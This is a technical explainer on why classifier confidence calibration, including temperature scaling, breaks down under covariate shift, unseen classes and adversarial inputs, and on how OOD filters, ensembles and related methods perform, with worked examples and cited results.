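# Why calibrated confidence fails on out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, and how such inputs are filtered

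## What it means for a classifier's confidence to be calibrated

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as an email to spam or ordinary mail, or a scan to a diagnosis. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples with known labels. Along with the class, a network returns a probability that the class is correct. The network is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given a probability of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. Calibration matters because users act on the probabilities. A hospital might accept the network's reading of a scan when the probability is high and send the scan to a doctor when it is low. If a wrong reading costs ten times as much as the doctor's time, the hospital does best to accept only readings with less than a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. A cutoff of 0.9 achieves this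 only if the network is calibrated.

Engineers can check calibration, and largely repair it, on test inputs that resemble the training data. But confidence can stop matching accuracy on pictures of things the network never learned, familiar things in unfamiliar form, and inputs designed to cause errors. Researchers have therefore proposed filters designed to reject such inputs before anyone acts on the probability.

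### Logits, softmax and confidence

For each input, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For three classes with logits 4, 1 and 0, the powers are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, their total is about 58.3, and the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability, 0.94 here, is the classifier's confidence.

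Nothing in this arithmetic makes answers given with 0.94 confidence right 94% of the time. Training does push confidence toward that frequency. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that, with unlimited data, the usual training losses are lowest when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Real networks learn from limited data and overfit them, so their calibration needs to be checked.

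### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value c between 0 and 1,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = c) = c,

where the probability runs over a joint distribution of inputs and labels. In words: among the inputs that receive confidence c, the classifier gets a fraction c right. The distribution is part of the definition. A skin-lesion classifier can be calibrated on photographs from one clinic and miscalibrated on those from another, so the claim "this classifier is calibrated" is incomplete until someone names the inputs. The definition also concerns groups only. For 100 predictions at 0.8 it implies 80 right answers and gives no hint which 80.

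A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence is lower. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that the same classifier can be both at different levels of confidence, and considers overconfidence worse because it gives a false sense of security.

The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the test predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

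ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. A cautious user might prefer the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.1 here.

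Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned. Wide bins lower the estimate because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out, while narrow bins raise it because each holds few predictions, so their accuracy varies by chance. Minderer and colleagues found that for one family of networks, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated. Small differences in ECE between studies are therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

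Calibration also differs from accuracy. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input. If 70% of the data belong to class 1, a program that always answers "class 1, confidence 0.7" is perfectly calibrated but useless. It lacks refinement, the ability to separate inputs it will get right from inputs it will get wrong. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), adds a penalty for poor calibration to a penalty for poor refinement. The constant classifier scores 0 on calibration and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on refinement, while a classifier that is always right at confidence 1 scores 0 on both. A classifier can also be accurate but badly calibrated, such as a network that is right 95% of the time at a constant confidence of 0.6.

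### Temperature scaling

Engineers usually correct calibration after training, most often with temperature scaling. This method uses labelled examples held out from training to fit a single positive number T, the temperature. The system then divides all logits by T before applying the softmax.

With the logits 4, 1 and 0 from above, a temperature of 1 leaves the confidence at 0.94. A temperature of 2 changes the logits to 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities to about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The confidence drops, but the predicted class stays the same because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the confidence to above 0.99. Very high temperatures push all classes towards equal probability, and temperatures near zero push the confidence towards 1. Calibrating an overconfident network therefore requires a temperature above 1, and calibrating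 an underconfident one requires a temperature below 1.

To fit T, one computes the logits for the held-out examples and picks the value of T that minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a standard optimiser finds the minimum quickly. At the minimum, the loss on the held-out labels equals the loss one would expect if the labels were drawn from the rescaled probabilities. They also show that there is no minimum if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, because the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 1. With a small held-out set, a classifier can get a perfect score by luck, and the fit then makes it overconfident.

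Matrix scaling, one of the more flexible repairs, applies a full linear transformation to the logits, which can change the predicted class and therefore the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method that never changes the predicted class. Because temperature scaling uses only one number, it moves every confidence in the same direction. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence both on inputs the network handles well and on those it handles badly.

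### What measurements have found

The method became popular through the work of Guo and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that the networks of that time were markedly overconfident. They compared LeNet, a small network design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet. On most of their image and text datasets, the ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 0.013, while matrix scaling, which had thousands of parameters to fit on a small held-out set, raised it to 0.255.

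They also examined how the overconfidence arises, without claiming to prove a cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence in them. Larger networks have more capacity to do this. In the experiments, ECE rose with network depth and width, with batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training), and with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities on test data got worse.

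More accurate networks are not always worse calibrated, though for a few years that looked like the trend. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that several of the newest families were both highly accurate and well calibrated on ordinary test images. These included the Vision Transformer (ViT), which borrows its architecture from language models, and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses the convolutions that older image networks rely on. Within most families, the larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. One model had an ECE of about 0.018 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was the main influence on calibration.

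Later comparisons disagree about which architecture is better calibrated, so architecture alone is unlikely to determine calibration. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was better calibrated on ImageNet than a comparable ViT, and suggests that training data and objectives could matter more than architecture. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ViT was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038 against 0.094 for ConvNeXt. Their ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence was too low. Two other recent networks, BEiT and EVA, were also underconfident.

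Label smoothing is one plausible source of underconfidence, though Hekler and colleagues did not isolate a cause. It trains the network towards a target of, say, 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), the networks trained this way were all underconfident, with temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68. The twelve fine-tuned text classifiers in *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) were instead all overconfident, with temperatures between 1.32 and 1.52.

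According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), pretrained language models, even small ones, are well calibrated at answering questions when the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning are added together. Instruction tuning, which turns such a model into an assistant, worsens calibration, and so does letting the model reason at length before it answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, on average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1.

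Temperature scaling corrects both overconfidence and underconfidence, as long as the test data resemble the held-out data. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 in the study by Hekler and colleagues, and it left all twelve mental-health classifiers with an ECE below 0.011. It worked less well on the brain-scan benchmark, where it halved one network's ECE, from 0.062 to 0.031, but the Brier score on the test set stayed the same or got slightly worse. The networks had been 98–99% accurate on the held-out scans, and the temperatures fitted there made them too confident on the harder test set.

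### Covariate shift, unseen classes and adversarial inputs

All such recalibration methods assume, as Guo and colleagues do, that training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution. An input from that distribution is called in-distribution. Inputs can depart from it in ways that require different remedies.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network trained on photographs of dogs that then receives drawings of dogs. In text, a classifier trained to tell praise from complaint in film reviews might receive reviews of kitchen appliances. In both cases, the correct label is still one the classifier can choose, and it may well do so.

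A classifier cannot give the right answer for an input from a class it wasn't trained on. A network trained to tell cats from dogs, for example, must call a fox one or the other. Such classifiers rely on what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed set assumption, that no classes exist beyond those in the training data. Drawings of dogs and pictures of foxes are both out-of-distribution (OOD) for this network, and some authors use "covariate shift" for both. Distinguishing them is useful because the network's accuracy might be 60% or 90% on the drawings but is zero on the foxes.

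An adversarial input is one that someone has selected or altered to make the classifier err, so the choice of inputs depends on the classifier's mistakes. An attacker might change the pixels of a dog photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network labels it a cat. A user might write an insult with digits in place of some letters so that a moderation classifier lets it pass. Selection alone can be enough. ImageNet-A, one of the test sets that Minderer and colleagues used, consists of unmodified photographs selected because they were hard for a standard network to classify.

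### Filters and their error rates

A filter, or detector, computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean more suspicious inputs, the filter rejects inputs that score at or above the threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence, treating lower confidence as more suspicious.

A filter's miss rate is the share of unwanted inputs it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it rejects. If a filter receives 1,000 ordinary photographs and 200 pictures of unseen classes, and it rejects 50 of the ordinary photographs and accepts 60 of the pictures of unseen classes, its false-alarm rate is 5% and its miss rate is 30%. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Researchers working on OOD detection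 conventionally set the threshold so that the filter accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, and report the miss rate at that threshold.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a filter separates unwanted inputs from ordinary ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unwanted input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. For example, if three ordinary inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and two unwanted ones score 0.4 and 0.9, the unwanted input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

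The literature uses "false positive" in two opposite senses. Many OOD papers, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) to *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), treat the ordinary input as the "positive" case. Their false positive is an unwanted input that the filter accepts, and their FPR@95 is the miss rate described above. Work on attack detection treats the attack as positive, so its false positive is an ordinary input that the filter rejects. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) documents that OOD papers switch between the two senses without saying so, which means that either rate could be labelled FPR@95 in a table. It reports both rates for the same filters. One filter, meant to keep pictures of textures out of a ten-class photograph classifier,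 accepted 46% of the textures when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the ordinary photographs. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the textures, the filter rejected 67% of the ordinary photographs.

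## Why a calibration guarantee holds only for the inputs it was measured on

Temperature scaling makes a classifier's confidence match its accuracy on held-out data. Users need the match to hold for later inputs too, but it often fails when those inputs come from a different distribution. Calibration is defined over a particular distribution, so this can happen to any classifier, however well trained.

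### The argument

Write a(x) for the chance that the classifier's answer on input x is correct. For a clear photograph this may be close to 1, and for a scan on which experts disagree it may be 0.6. The argument has four steps:

1. Accuracy at confidence c is the average of a(x) over the inputs that receive confidence c.
2. Each input counts in this average in proportion to how often it occurs.
3. A new distribution changes how often inputs occur, and may contain inputs that never occurred before.
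4. Accuracy at confidence c can therefore change, even though the classifier gives every input the same confidence as before.

Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.8 to equal numbers of sharp and blurred photographs, and gets 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones right. Its accuracy on these photographs is 80%, so it is calibrated at 0.8. If a worse camera raises the blurred share to 90%, accuracy at that confidence falls to 68% (0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.95). This is a covariate shift, since only the mix of photographs has changed.

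Accuracy would have stayed at 80% if the classifier had been right 80% of the time on both sharp and blurred photographs. More generally, a classifier whose confidence equals a(x) for every input stays calibrated under covariate shift. Calibration on a test set is a much weaker condition, and a test set can rarely establish that equality for every input because most inputs occur in it only once.

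Calibration can also fail on a new task when accuracy stays the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, construct a counterexample for "judges", language models that estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. Their judge gives probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often, and on the original task both match the fraction of answers that are correct. On a new task, answers rated 1/4 are correct 3/4 of the time, and answers rated 3/4 are correct 1/4 of the time. Half of the answers are correct on each task, but every probability on the new task is off by 1/2.

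### Mixing in inputs from unseen classes

Inputs from an unseen class do the most damage, because a(x) is zero for all of them. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on ordinary inputs, and a fraction q of the inputs at confidence c come from unseen classes. The other 1 − q are ordinary inputs, which the classifier gets right with probability c. Then

accuracy at confidence c = (1 − q) × c + q × 0 = c(1 − q).

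The fraction q can differ a great deal from the unseen share of all traffic. If that share is u, and the classifier gives confidence c to a share s of the unseen inputs and a share r of the ordinary ones, then

q = us / (us + (1 − u)r).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs come from unseen classes, and the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to half of these and to 20% of the 900 ordinary inputs. That puts 50 unseen and 180 ordinary inputs at 0.9, so q, the unseen share, is 50/230, or about 0.22. The classifier gets 162 of the 180 ordinary inputs right and none of the 50 unseen ones, so its accuracy at 0.9 is 162/230, or about 0.70. A hospital that accepts all 230 readings expects 23 errors and gets 68.

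An engineer with labels for this traffic could recalibrate the classifier to report 0.70 instead of 0.90. That would match its average accuracy over the 230 inputs but be wrong for both groups, because the classifier still gets 90% of the ordinary inputs right and every unseen input wrong. With a cutoff of 0.9, the hospital would send all 230 scans to a doctor, including the 180 ordinary ones it could have accepted.

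The 0.70 also depends on the mix of traffic. Accuracy on these inputs rises to 0.88 if the unseen share of traffic falls from 10% to 1%, and drops to 0.43 if the share grows to 30%. Any recalibration that uses only the confidence has the same defect, because it must give the same number to every input with the same confidence.

When an input belongs to none of a softmax classifier's classes, the correct confidence is zero, but the classifier cannot output it because the largest of K probabilities that sum to one is at least 1/K. A network that classifies images as cats or dogs therefore gives a fox a confidence of at least 0.5 at any temperature.

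### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of how different methods perform under shift. They trained residual networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They applied 16 corruptions, such as blur, to the test images at five strengths each, giving 80 altered versions of each test set. They fitted the temperature on unaltered images, as an engineer would before deployment.

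They compared temperature scaling with several methods that average many predictions. Dropout switches off random parts of a network in repeated passes and averages the results. The ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. Variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight, did best on handwritten digits but was hard to train on larger datasets.

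The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the altered test sets.

| Data | ECE | Untreated | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
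| Criteo advertising | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Criteo advertising | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

On images, temperature scaling still did better than no adjustment, but its error grew quickly as the corruption got stronger. On the Criteo data, where a network predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement, it did worse than no adjustment. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in this data by replacing category values with random ones, which roughly mimics old products disappearing and new ones arriving. They concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

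They also tested classes absent from training. One network learned to sort posts from ten online newsgroups and was then tested on posts from ten others. Temperature scaling did not noticeably raise its uncertainty on them. Another set of classifiers learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences and was tested on a mix of these and 60 unseen classes. Even with an ensemble, the best method here, predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right less than 65% of the time. If the ensemble was calibrated on the ten known classes, the mixture formula implies that more than a quarter of these confident predictions were made on unseen bacteria, since 0.9 × (1 − q) is below 0.65 only when q is above 0.28.

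### Newer models

Minderer and colleagues also found that calibration worsened as they corrupted images, but more slowly for the newer Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer than for older designs. Under strong corruption, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones in most families, the reverse of the pattern on ordinary images. The families that best combined accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also did so on several naturally shifted test sets. These results are compatible with those of Ovadia and colleagues, who compared repairs to the same network rather than different networks.

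For some recent networks, calibration improves under shift. Hekler and colleagues found that the ECE of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA fell as corruption grew. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. This happens because the recent networks are underconfident on ordinary images, and shift lowers their accuracy relative to their confidence, which brings the two closer together.

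Recalibration removes this margin by raising an underconfident network's confidence, which is then too high on corrupted images. Temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest corruption strength and by 0.034 at the highest. Underconfidence did not offset the effect of corruption on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, calibration error again rose with classification error, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT.

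The worst recent results come from satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained networks, each with a simple classifier on top, on images covered with artificial cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under medium-strength cloud and 15% at full strength. At full strength, the expected calibration error (ECE) of individual networks ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and nearly all were overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clear images did not help the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images. Under medium-strength cloud, their ECE was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it. These networks were already well calibrated on clear images, so the fitting changed little.

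The ranking of the 16 networks by ECE on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). This is less encouraging than what Minderer and colleagues found. It may be because the calibration errors on clear images were small and close together, averaging 0.034 for the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.038 for the general-purpose ones, so their order may reflect little more than chance.

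Text models show a milder version of the problem. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a 2026 study of a text classifier, putting the test text in capitals lowered accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. Recalibrating on the original text reduced the ECE on the capitalised text to 0.169, while recalibrating on capitalised text reduced it to 0.116. The original recalibration therefore achieved about 63% of the reduction possible with refitting.

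Methods designed for language models can also work reasonably well outside their calibration data, though without a guarantee. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its method's guarantee no longer holds when the data shift between calibration and testing. When the calibration and test data were in different languages, the method's ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own token probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, reports lower ECE than the strongest competing method on two question sets unlike its mathematical training data, but says that calibration on such questions is still challenging.

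### Labelled data from the new distribution

Recalibrating on new inputs requires either labels for them or an assumption about how the labels behave. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a small example. Suppose all the new inputs are identical, and the judge's answer is correct with probability 1/4 in one case and 3/4 in another. Without labels the two cases look the same, so any method must report the same number in both, and that number is off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

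Recalibrating on a few labelled examples from a new task can be safer than reusing a calibration fitted on another task. Afrin and Shihab tested eight judges on eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarisation, and recalibrated each judge for one task using data from another. They used Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset. In 34% of 448 such transfers, the result had a worse Brier score than the original probabilities. Temperature scaling, which fits only one number, did harm in only 9% of cases when fitted on just 16 labelled examples from the new task.

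The uncorrected judges were badly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.393, so almost any correction could help. For four stronger judges, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened calibration in 55% of transfers. Proving that an old calibration has failed takes far more labels than replacing it. Afrin and Shihab's statistical test for such failures detected only 13% of them with 1,024 labels.

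A richer calibrator can learn from labelled examples which patterns in the logits tend to accompany errors. *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets* (Shao, Yang and Ren, 2020) adds a "misclassified" class to the calibrator, which takes all the logits as input and lowers the confidence when such patterns appear. Two inputs with the same original confidence can therefore receive different new ones. For each new dataset, a simplified version has to relearn only K + 2 numbers for a K-class problem, so a small labelled sample is enough.

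All these methods assume that someone notices the change and labels a sample, and that later traffic resembles that sample. If the sample contains foxes, the calibrator of Shao and colleagues can learn to assign low confidence to the logits that foxes produce. It cannot learn this for a class that first appears after the labelling. If the unseen share of traffic changes, the fitted numbers also become outdated, as the mixture formula describes.

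### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, an engineer can reuse the old labels through importance weighting. This method weights each held-out example by its density ratio, which is its probability density under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. Estimating the ratio requires only unlabelled inputs from both distributions. In the camera example, blurred photographs go from 50% to 90% of the inputs at confidence 0.8, so each gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each sharp one gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The weighted accuracy on the old data is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.68, which equals the accuracy on the new data.

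*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) states the general result: the calibration loss on the new distribution equals the weighted loss on the old one. In symbols, with w(x) for the density ratio,

average loss on new data = average of w(x) × loss on old data.

The equality holds only if the chance of each label given the input stays the same and every kind of input in the new distribution also occurs in the old one. Without the second condition, some new inputs would have no corresponding old examples to weight.

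Afrin and Shihab show how much depends on the second assumption. When they simulated a strong covariate shift with overlapping inputs, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as low as with the true ratios. On real transfers between tasks, the score was 0.362 with or without weighting. A simple program could tell the texts of two tasks apart almost perfectly, so no old example resembled the new ones more than any other, and all received nearly equal weights. They measured overlap by the words in each question, and note that representing the text another way might reveal more overlap.

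Unseen classes violate at least one of the assumptions. If no held-out picture looks like a fox, there is nothing to weight more heavily. If some held-out pictures of dogs do look like foxes, weighting them more heavily fits the calibrator to treat "dog" as the correct label for such pictures.

### Calibration within many subgroups

Importance weighting has to be redone for every new distribution. Multicalibration is meant to cover many distributions in advance by requiring calibration within each of many overlapping subgroups as well as on average. In the camera example, it would replace the shared confidence of 0.8 with 0.95 for sharp photographs and 0.65 for blurred ones, and both numbers would stay correct whatever the proportion of each.

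The general form replaces subgroups with a collection H of functions that weight the inputs. For every function h in H and every confidence c, the following average should be close to zero:

average of h(x) × (correct − c) over inputs with confidence c,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If H contains the density ratio w(x) of some covariate shift, then the condition holds for h = w, and by the equation in the previous section the classifier is calibrated on the new distribution too. A theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) covers the case where H can only approximate the ratio. The engineer needs no data from the new distribution, not even unlabelled inputs.

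The guarantee extends only to shifts that H can express. A classifier calibrated separately on sharp and blurred photographs can still become miscalibrated if the blurred ones change from mostly dogs to mostly cats. Finer groups cover more shifts but leave fewer labelled examples in each. No group contains an unseen class, because every group consists of labelled training or held-out data, so a fox in a sharp photograph would receive the sharp group's confidence of 0.95.

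### Ensembles

Ensembles need no information about the new distribution, but they rely on separately trained networks agreeing on familiar inputs and disagreeing on unfamiliar ones. If three networks give a blurred cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 of being a cat, the average is 0.67, which is less confident than any of the three predictions. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks give most of the benefit, and that widening a single network gives none of it under medium or strong corruption.

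Later studies disagreed about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this with 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Ensembles of three networks had lower calibration error under shift than their members, regardless of the recalibration method. The best results came from ensembles of foundation models, which are pretrained on very large datasets and were then fine-tuned for the task.

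Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while applying it after averaging gave better calibration on ordinary data in five of the eight tasks. This is probably because averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident on familiar inputs, which leaves a margin for the overconfidence that shift can cause, as with ConvNeXt and EVA.

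Agreement among networks doesn't prove they are right. On the Criteo data, the ensemble's upper-quartile ECE was slightly worse than a single untreated network's. Lehmann and colleagues trained five classifiers on top of the same pretrained satellite network. For one pretrained network, this lowered the ECE by 0.026 under medium cloud but raised it by 0.027 under full cloud. Classifiers that share most of their parts may differ too little in their predictions.

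The ensemble method works on an unseen class only if the networks disagree about it. Their training doesn't ensure this, because they all learned from the same classes and may all mistake a fox for a dog. Even complete disagreement only lowers the average confidence towards 1/K, where K is the number of known classes. The ensemble can instead be used as a filter that rejects inputs on which the networks disagree.

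### Letting unfamiliarity set the temperature

Other methods are designed to make the temperature respond to unfamiliar inputs. The simplest version that Roschewitz and colleagues tested adds a few unrelated photographs of textures to the data used for fitting. With about one texture for every ten ordinary images, single networks became better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks, including medical tasks unrelated to textures. On several tasks, calibration on ordinary data got worse. For ensembles, which are already less confident, adding textures often made calibration worse even under shift.

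Density-aware calibration gives each input its own temperature, based on how far the network's internal representation of the input is from those of the nearest training examples. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it helped substantially on mammograms, made little difference on many tasks, and worsened calibration on tissue slides in some combinations.

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success on a small self-driving car. One network predicts from the camera image whether the car will stay safe, and another tries to reconstruct the image. A large reconstruction error suggests an unusual image and changes the temperature. In tests with darkness, blur, biased steering and delayed processing, all absent from training, the average ECE was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best alternative.

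This requires that inputs with the same confidence and anomaly score have the same chance of a right answer, whatever caused the anomaly. Mao and colleagues state this as an assumption. It is plausible when every disturbance makes the same prediction harder, but it fails for unseen classes. A dark photograph of a dog and a clear photograph of a fox can have the same confidence and anomaly score, but a cat-and-dog classifier may well classify the dog correctly and will always misclassify the fox.

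## Why classifiers are confident about classes they have never seen

A cat-and-dog classifier cannot label a fox correctly, and it often assigns high confidence to its wrong label even though it could assign low confidence. The softmax function and the way a network's logits behave on inputs unlike its training data both contribute to this.

### The closed set of labels

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so even its lowest possible confidence is too high for an input from an unseen class. If a ten-class network gives each class 0.1, its prediction has a stated 10% chance of being right, but the true chance is zero.

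Softmax also discards information that might reveal an unfamiliar input. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every power of e by the same factor. The logits 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94, and so do −6, −9 and −10. A network could therefore give a fox very low logits for every class and still return a confidence of 0.94.

Even if a classifier gave every class equal probability, its output would be ambiguous, because that is also the right output for an ordinary image that is hard to classify. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any known class. Networks are uncertain about ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, although these are ordinary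 inputs. In the paper's tests, networks were about as certain about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as they were about ordinary photographs.

Training rewards a network only for learning features that separate the known classes from each other, not features that separate them from unseen classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and found that its internal representations of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, because its task had not required it to tell the two apart. The same happens with text. A language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own data, but a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of that data also accepted more than 92% of the examples from QNLI, a dataset built from questions and possible answers.

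Pretraining on more varied data helps because the network then learns features that its final task does not need, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet images from a difficult set of unseen classes, using examples of both. Even with features from the largest network in the study, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier could not fully separate them, and its AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1.0.

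Another option is to add an extra class for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues did this for a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### Why confidence grows with distance

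Classifiers are often confident about classes they have never seen because they extrapolate from their training data. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by weight alone, and its logit for "dog" exceeds its logit for "cat" by 0.5 for every kilogram above 8. A 12-kilogram animal gets a gap of 2 and a confidence in "dog" of 0.88. A 28-kilogram animal gets a gap of 10 and a confidence above 0.9999, which is reasonable if all the animals are cats or dogs. But a 408-kilogram horse gets a gap of 200, and the classifier labels it a dog with near certainty. The classifier has no data at such weights, so it extends the line it fitted to lighter animals.

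Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost every ReLU network behaves this way. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, and many image networks consist of such units. The theorem takes almost any input x and multiplies it by a growing number α. For some class k,

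confidence in class k at αx → 1 as α → ∞.

The proof starts with the units, each of which is either on, passing its value through, or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into regions, each with its own linear functions. Because the network has finitely many units, the number of regions is also finite. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

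The inputs αx form a straight ray from the origin. Once the ray leaves a region it cannot come back, because convexity would put the whole stretch in between inside the region too. With finitely many regions to cross, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is

logit of k at αx = α × s(k) + a(k),

where s(k) and a(k) are fixed numbers. The class with the largest slope s(k) wins, and its lead over any other class j is α × (s(k) − s(j)) + a(k) − a(j), which grows without limit. Softmax confidence depends only on these leads:

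confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead over class j)).

Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence approaches 1.

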